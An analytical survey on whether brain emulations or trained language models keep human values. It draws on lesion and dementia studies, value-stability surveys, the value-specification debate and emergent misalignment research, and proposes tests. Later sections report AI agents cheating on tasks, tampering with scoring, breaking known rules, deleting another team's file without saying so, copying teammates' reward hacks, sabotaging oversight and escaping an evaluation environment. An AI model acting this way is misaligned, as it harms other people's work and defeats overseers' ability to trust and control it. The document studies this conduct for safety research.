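In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. They compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The six had largely normal intelligence, could state ordinary moral rules, and answered many of the dilemmas as the others did. But they were considerably more willing to approve of doing something terrible for the greater good, such as smothering a crying baby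 to stop soldiers from finding a group in hiding.

*Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young and colleagues, 2010) describes nine similar patients. They thought it more permissible than other people did to try to harm someone and fail, for example by giving a person something one wrongly believes is poison. A utilitarian might reply that the six had lost nothing of value, but that is harder to say of these nine.

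Age at injury seems to matter. Anderson and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, studied two adults injured before they were sixteen months old. Their basic mental abilities were normal, but they had behaved badly for years and reasoned poorly about moral problems. People injured as adults usually keep their knowledge of moral rules. An emulation of an adult with a fault in this area might therefore do well in an interview about ethics.

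In behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, parts of the frontal and temporal lobes waste away. Sympathy and tact often fade while memory is still fairly good. *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Liljegren and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 2,397 patients at a clinic in California. It found criminal behaviour during the illness in 64 of the 171 patients with this dementia (37%), compared with 42 of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease (8%). Typical offences included theft, trespassing and unwanted sexual advances.

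Some of these patients may have lost only their self-control and still cared as much as ever about other people's property, but loss of control is probably not the whole explanation. *An investigation of moral judgement in frontotemporal dementia* (Mendez et al., 2005) compared 26 patients who had frontotemporal dementia with 26 who had Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. The patients with frontotemporal dementia still knew the moral rules, but their judgements were abnormal when a dilemma depended on an emotional reaction to harming someone.

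For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols asked 248 family members of people with degenerative diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character made patients seem like a different person much more than memory loss did. This counts against judging an emulation mainly by its memories and skills.

### Dopamine drugs and new desires

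Drugs resemble modelling errors more closely than injuries do, because they change how the brain works but leave its wiring in place. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, and many take dopamine agonists, which imitate it. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) surveyed 3,090 patients. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1% had a problem with gambling, buying, sex or binge eating, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one.

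That survey recorded patients at one moment, so it missed people whose problems came later or had already ended. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients and estimated that over five years 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop such a disorder, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. Doctors did not assign the drugs at random, and patients who receive agonists tend to be younger, which could explain part of the difference. But the disorders gradually cleared up after patients stopped the drugs, so the drugs were probably a cause.

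It is less clear that the drugs change anyone's final values. A retired teacher who has never gambled might start taking an agonist and lose her savings on slot machines, yet still be able to explain why gambling is foolish, and perhaps feel ashamed of it. The values she holds on reflection seem to have survived, although they no longer control what she does. A powerful emulation in her position could still be dangerous, but it could at least recognise the problem and ask for help. People with frontotemporal dementia, by contrast, often have little insight into how they have changed, and an emulation with a similar fault might see no reason to let anyone repair it.

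### Injury and modelling error

These cases show that a mind can keep working after its motives change, which refutes a strict version of the all-or-nothing claim, but they do not show that a flawed emulation would probably lose its morals. Researchers study these patients because something striking happened to them. In Weintraub's survey, most people taking an agonist had none of the four problems at the time.

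An injury also destroys particular tissue, whereas many errors in a model would be small and scattered. The Alzheimer's patients in California may be a better, though still rough, comparison for scattered errors. Their disease usually damages memory early, and few of them broke the law. That fits Shulman's expectation that a poor copy's faults would be noticeable because it would work badly.

Damage in different places can still affect the same function. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018), by Darby and colleagues, examined scans of 17 people who began breaking the law after a brain injury. The injuries were in different places, but the injured areas were all connected to the same network. A systematic error, such as an unrecorded receptor, would occur throughout the brain, more like the effect of a drug that acts on one receptor. The all-or-nothing claim is therefore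 plausible for random errors but doubtful for systematic ones.

### How stable adults' values are

Evidence from healthy adults is more encouraging, at least about drift. Researchers ask people how important each of a list of values is to them, such as security, pleasure or helping others, and repeat the questions later. They usually report a rank-order correlation, which compares how people rank relative to one another on a value each time. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the ranking, and 0 if people's earlier places don't help predict their later ones.

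Milton Rokeach, who developed one of the first such surveys, reported typical correlations of about 0.7 over 14 to 16 months in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). Some of the apparent change was measurement noise, because the correlation was about 0.8 even over a few weeks. Dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives about 0.88 as a rough estimate of how stable the values themselves were. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont and colleagues followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and also found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another.

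More data exist on personality traits, such as how sociable or conscientious someone is. In *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies and adjusted the results to an interval of about seven years. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.54 at college age, 0.64 at thirty and 0.74 between fifty and seventy. If values follow the same pattern, copying a sixty-year-old would be safer than copying a student.

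But the correlation can be high even when values have changed a lot. If everyone in a country came to care half as much about strangers, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. The average level of each value therefore matters too.

People's average values do shift when their circumstances change. For *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (2011), Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed 145 people before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After moving, the migrants put more weight on security and on concern for all people, and less on power and achievement. Some of these changes had reversed by a later follow-up. For *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (2022), Daniel and colleagues surveyed 2,321 Australians before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Australians' values had been fairly steady before the pandemic, but in 2020 they put more weight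 on safety and conformity, and less on independence and novelty.

War is harder to study because researchers have seldom questioned the same people before it began. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) reviews studies that compared people who had experienced more violence with people who had experienced less. Those who had experienced more tended to cooperate more and to take a larger part in community life, although they often favoured their own group.

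In all these cases people changed how much weight they gave to familiar values, and there is no sign that any value vanished. This gives some support to the view that small distortions are tolerable. But a questionnaire measures what people say is important to them, and it doesn't separate final values from instrumental ones. Migrants, for example, may rate security more highly because they have less of it. A questionnaire could also miss a real loss, since the patients who could still recite moral rules after their injuries might well have answered much as they would have before.

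The people in these studies also kept human bodies and lived ordinary lifespans. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much the body matters. Some researchers think an emulation would need an accurate simulation of the original person's hormones and body chemistry to keep the same temperament and drives. Others point out that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else. But losing a leg is a much smaller change than losing every hormone, so the second argument only supports giving an emulation a simplified body, not leaving it without one.

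Surveys also cannot show what happens to people's values over several centuries. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true correlation between people's values three years apart is 0.9. If each period's changes build on the last, the correlation falls to about 0.35 after thirty years and 0.03 after a century. If instead two thirds of the variation between people is permanent, it never falls below about 0.67. Studies lasting a few decades can rule out only the fastest kinds of decay, so a part of someone's character that looks permanent over forty years might still fade over four hundred.

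### Experiments that would settle more

Researchers could already test patients before and after they have planned brain surgery or start taking a dopamine agonist. They could use questionnaires, offer choices that require a real sacrifice, such as giving money to a stranger, and ask relatives what had changed. The results would show which values people lose most easily while their intelligence stays intact.

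Brain copying could be tested first on flies, which can learn to avoid a smell. Experimenters would train half of a group to avoid one smell and half to avoid another, then scan each brain and give the scans to modellers who did not know which smell each fly had learned to avoid. If the emulations avoided the right smell, a learned preference would have survived copying. With twenty flies, at least fifteen correct results would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Flies also have individual habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left, so the experimenters could check whether each emulation behaved more like its own original than like the other flies.

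To test for drift, the modellers would then have to let the emulations keep learning, which the virtual flies of 2026 cannot do. They would compare the emulations with living flies given the same training. If the emulations' preferences changed faster than the living flies' did, or in a different direction, the model of learning would be wrong.

Researchers with a working mouse emulation could test the all-or-nothing claim directly. Mice suit the test because they look after their young, and neuroscientists have already found some of the cells involved. The researchers would add errors to the emulation gradually, at random in some copies and by weakening every receptor of one type in others. After each step they would check whether the mouse could still find its way through a maze and still fetched pups that had strayed from the nest. Losing both abilities together would support the claim.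 If the mouse still solved mazes after it stopped fetching its pups, an emulated person might also keep working well after she stopped caring about other people.

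## Whether training can give a designed mind human values

The case for copying brains assumes that the makers of a designed mind must specify its values and could easily leave one out. The developers of language models never write a list of values. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of people getting bored, keeping promises and grieving for friends, so the model learns a great deal about boredom, for instance, without anyone having to specify it. The developers then train the model towards the conduct they want, for instance by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing more like them.

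The fragility thesis can survive this change, because Yudkowsky allowed in 2011 that a machine might learn human values. But the worry that designers will forget something is now much weaker. The remaining worry is that a model might know human values without holding them, and people disagree about whether that was the worry all along.

### The dispute over specifying values

By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly, and it usually did what its users meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger think alignment easier than they had before. He split the problem into two tasks:

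- specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
- getting a powerful AI system to care about maximising that function.

Barnett claimed progress only on specifying the function. He argued that people could access GPT-4's understanding of human values. A machine that merely understands those values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good and which were bad, so developers could use its judgements as the function. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

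He also collected evidence that MIRI had once expected this to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail badly at tasks like this.

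Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply in 2024. He said he had always expected a superintelligence to know everything relevant about human preferences, and that the hard part was making it care. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device with no understanding, not an AI. He said the essay was about how much information has to get into whatever steers a powerful system. He guessed a few tens of thousands of bits, and used 13,333 as an example. The essay left open how hard it would be to put them there, which might be as easy as having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions.

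That is less than two kilobytes, or about a page of text. A language model takes in vastly more, so the amount of information is clearly not the obstacle. The difficulty is making the right page shape the model's motives as well as its knowledge.

Each side was partly right about what MIRI had claimed, because MIRI treated specification as a serious problem but did not think solving it would be enough. In its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI called it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions, even for simple tasks. It also warned that even if a system was clever enough to work out the intended goals, its makers would still have to build it to pursue them. MIRI even suggested that machines could learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats.

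Part of the disagreement is about timing. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected AI to understand language only shortly before it became as capable as people, too late to help with alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. The timing matters because a machine can hardly care about human values before it understands them. If only machines too powerful to correct had understood those values, nobody could have trained them safely. Instead, developers can train fairly weak systems to act on what they understand.

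One response to Yudkowsky was that language models already act on what they know about human values. They carry out instructions as people intend them, which is better evidence about motives than a correct answer in an ethics quiz. The respondent also asked how capable a system would have to be before the predicted trouble began, and whether it would count against Yudkowsky's theory if a model matched the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down. This is a fair question, because if the theory predicts trouble only in systems more powerful than any yet built, people cannot test it until it is too late to act on the result.

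Barnett's function is still a proxy. GPT-4's judgements about burning buildings may be as good as a person's, but a very powerful optimiser would search for cases where they fail. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and correctly points out that Yudkowsky's essay asked only for the judgements the user would make. But an ordinary person's snap judgement about how to arrange a galaxy might also be poor, so extremal Goodhart remains a problem.

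Yudkowsky and Soares still think that human data helps only a little. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. The chance of success is astronomically higher but still negligible. They expect a powerful AI to have drives only loosely related to human concepts, and they call caring in exactly the right way a "narrow target". The comparison is unfair because training corrects a model's errors. But trainers correct only what a model does, and different motives could produce the same behavior.

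### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of narrow training could change a model's behavior broadly. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

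In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on one kind of answer at a time, then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

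Training on wrong answers produced misaligned models in every subject, while training on right answers did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Rewarding a model for inaccurate answers, without giving it any bad examples, also made it misaligned.

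The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. Edward Turner and colleagues got a much smaller model to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while almost all its answers remained coherent. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six small models became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. When Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad data, bad health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up a quarter of the data, and insecure code did when it made up three quarters.

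Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. The researchers looked for features that had become more active after the bad training. The most important one responded strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

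They suggest that a model first learns to imitate many sorts of character by training on human writing. If it is then trained to give bad advice, it can easily improve by acting more like a character who would give it, and such a character does other bad things too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. By strengthening single features, they raised the rate of misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Human writing therefore gives a model villains to imitate as well as moral knowledge. People read about villains too, but learning to write careless code doesn't usually make them behave like villains.

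Imitating a character may not explain the whole effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on real people's answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to suggest a villain for the model to imitate, so some of the damage may be forgetting, in which new training overwrites part of what the model had learned about behaving well.

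### Whether learned values are fragile or hang together

These experiments support the pessimists in one way, because a few thousand training examples on a subject far from ethics were enough to spoil good conduct that a company had deliberately trained into its model. If good conduct is so easy to disturb, it might not survive years of further training.

But they also count against the idea of a designed mind that has every value except one. The model trained on bad car advice developed other faults too, instead of remaining a kind and honest adviser who was wrong only about brakes. The earlier calculation that gave designers only a 36% chance of getting all twenty values right treated the values as independent. If a trained model holds its values as parts of one character, its chance of having all twenty could be much higher. A failure would also be easier to notice, much as Shulman expected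 of a badly copied brain.

Some evidence suggests that the parts are hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and others, who found that a model learns to be bad in general more easily than it learns to be bad in only one subject. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to see if a model could learn to give risky financial advice equally well with less harm to its general conduct, and found no schedule that made a meaningful difference.

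The parts do not always change together, though. Zhang and colleagues found that a misaligned model might give harmful answers to some questions and harmless answers to others. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they used a more realistic kind of bad training, teaching a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. This is closer to what the fragility thesis describes, since the model passed a broad test even though something important had gone wrong.

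The framing of training prompts also affects what a model learns. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can prevent emergent misalignment, as Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog. That makes sense if the model is learning what sort of character it is, because someone who writes insecure code on request isn't necessarily malicious.

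Repairing a misaligned model at first looked easy. Wang and colleagues used only about 120 examples of secure code to restore good behavior in a model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Easily damaged values would be much less worrying if they were also easy to restore than if they never recovered.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model recovered after about 40 good examples and then seemed to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They worked with one fairly small model, so their result does not overturn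 OpenAI's, but it shows how the effect of a superficial feature of the data can look like a change of values.

### How current models behave

Companies don't usually train their models on bad advice, so the conduct of the models they release is more direct evidence of what training can achieve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space on a shared system, and the agent deleted a large file that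 another team was still using and didn't report it.

The table gives the results for eight of the twenty models, including four figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
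| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All these models learned from human writing, so human writing alone doesn't make a model conscientious. Even two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight. Much of the difference probably comes from what developers do after the first stage of training, although the models also differ in size and ability. The best results show that developers can make cheating rare, though a rate of 0.8% still means about eight cases in a thousand tasks.

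Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading AI models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five cheated without being prompted to, The Next Web reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating in the records, and it treats the counts as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

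Some of the models knew the rules they were breaking. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models seem to have known a value without holding it, or at least without holding it firmly enough to give up a goal for it. People who park illegally because they are late do the same, and most of them still care about other people.

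Whether an agent cheats can depend more on its teammates than on its own past behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so a belief that cheating was allowed may have contributed but cannot fully explain the result.

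The habit carried over when Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Human values also shift under social pressure, but the surveys of migrants and of people in the pandemic found no shift this abrupt. A low rate of cheating in an agent that works alone is therefore weak evidence about how a large group of such agents would behave.

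Cheating can also do harm outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA reports that in August Anthropic published a study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

### What conduct in a test can show

These tests measure what models do in particular situations while people can still watch them and switch them off, but the fragility thesis is about what a mind would pursue if nobody could stop it. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as holding that people can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want outside the training context. If that is right, even a perfect score on every existing test would be only slightly reassuring.

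A model's conduct in one situation usually gives some evidence about its conduct in similar ones, but this evidence is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, draws a reasonable inference from small tasks to important ones. Inferring that a model will be honest on important tasks because it was honest on small ones is much riskier, since it may have had no reason to be dishonest on the small ones.

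Missing values are particularly hard to detect by testing an agent on small tasks. An agent with no concern for novelty could write honest code, refuse to help with weapons and comfort a lonely user. Its lack of concern would matter only once it had the power to shape the world, so a test such as asking it to tidy a shared disk would not reveal the gap.

People judge one another mostly by conduct too. A company that promotes a bookkeeper to treasurer has seen her handle small sums honestly, but has never seen what she would do with millions and no auditor. It trusts her partly because it knows what people are usually like, and it is sometimes wrong. The same knowledge would help us judge an emulation, although nobody has dealt with a person who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else.

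People have much less experience of how artificial minds change as they gain power than of how humans do. Rewarding a model for good conduct may also produce something like Yudkowsky's alien actress, who plays a character without sharing its aims. A capable model may recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. However, researchers can put the same model through thousands of situations, start it afresh each time and examine its internal activity, which no employer can do with a human employee.

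### Experiments that would settle more

Researchers could test directly whether anyone would notice a missing value. They would train pairs of models identically, except that for one model in each pair they would filter out examples of a single value, such as the love of novelty, and reward indifference to it. Auditors who did not know which model was which would then try to pick out the incomplete one in each pair. An auditor who was only guessing would get ten pairs out of ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

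The auditors could give each model control of a simulated society with plentiful resources and watch for anything that disappeared as the model's control grew. They could also monitor the model's internal features, since in the OpenAI experiments the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers. If auditors failed to find gaps that researchers had put there on purpose, then finding none in a commercial model would be only weak evidence that it had none.

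Other experiments could test whether learned values last. Researchers would train a well-behaved model for one legitimate job after another, such as drafting contracts, answering chemistry questions and selling insurance, without any further training in good conduct. After each job they would repeat the same broad tests of its conduct, keeping features such as the length of the training answers constant. If the model's conduct got a little worse at first and then levelled off, its values would look fairly stable. If it kept getting worse, the model's values would be drifting, and its makers would have to keep correcting them.

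Researchers could also try to train one value out of a model, such as concern for privacy. If the model became worse in every other way too, that would be further evidence that trained values are linked. If it lost only its concern for privacy and otherwise behaved well, a designed mind could lack one part of human values, and its makers might not notice.

How a model would behave with great power is the hardest thing to test, but researchers could approach it in steps. They could rank many models by how often each cheats on small tasks, then give each one control of a simulated company, city and country, with as few signs as possible that the setting is artificial. If the most honest models also abused their power least, and the ranking held as the stakes rose, developers would have some reason to expect it to hold at slightly higher stakes. If the ranking broke down between the company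 and the city, the fact that a model rarely cheats on small tasks would be no reason to trust it with a country.
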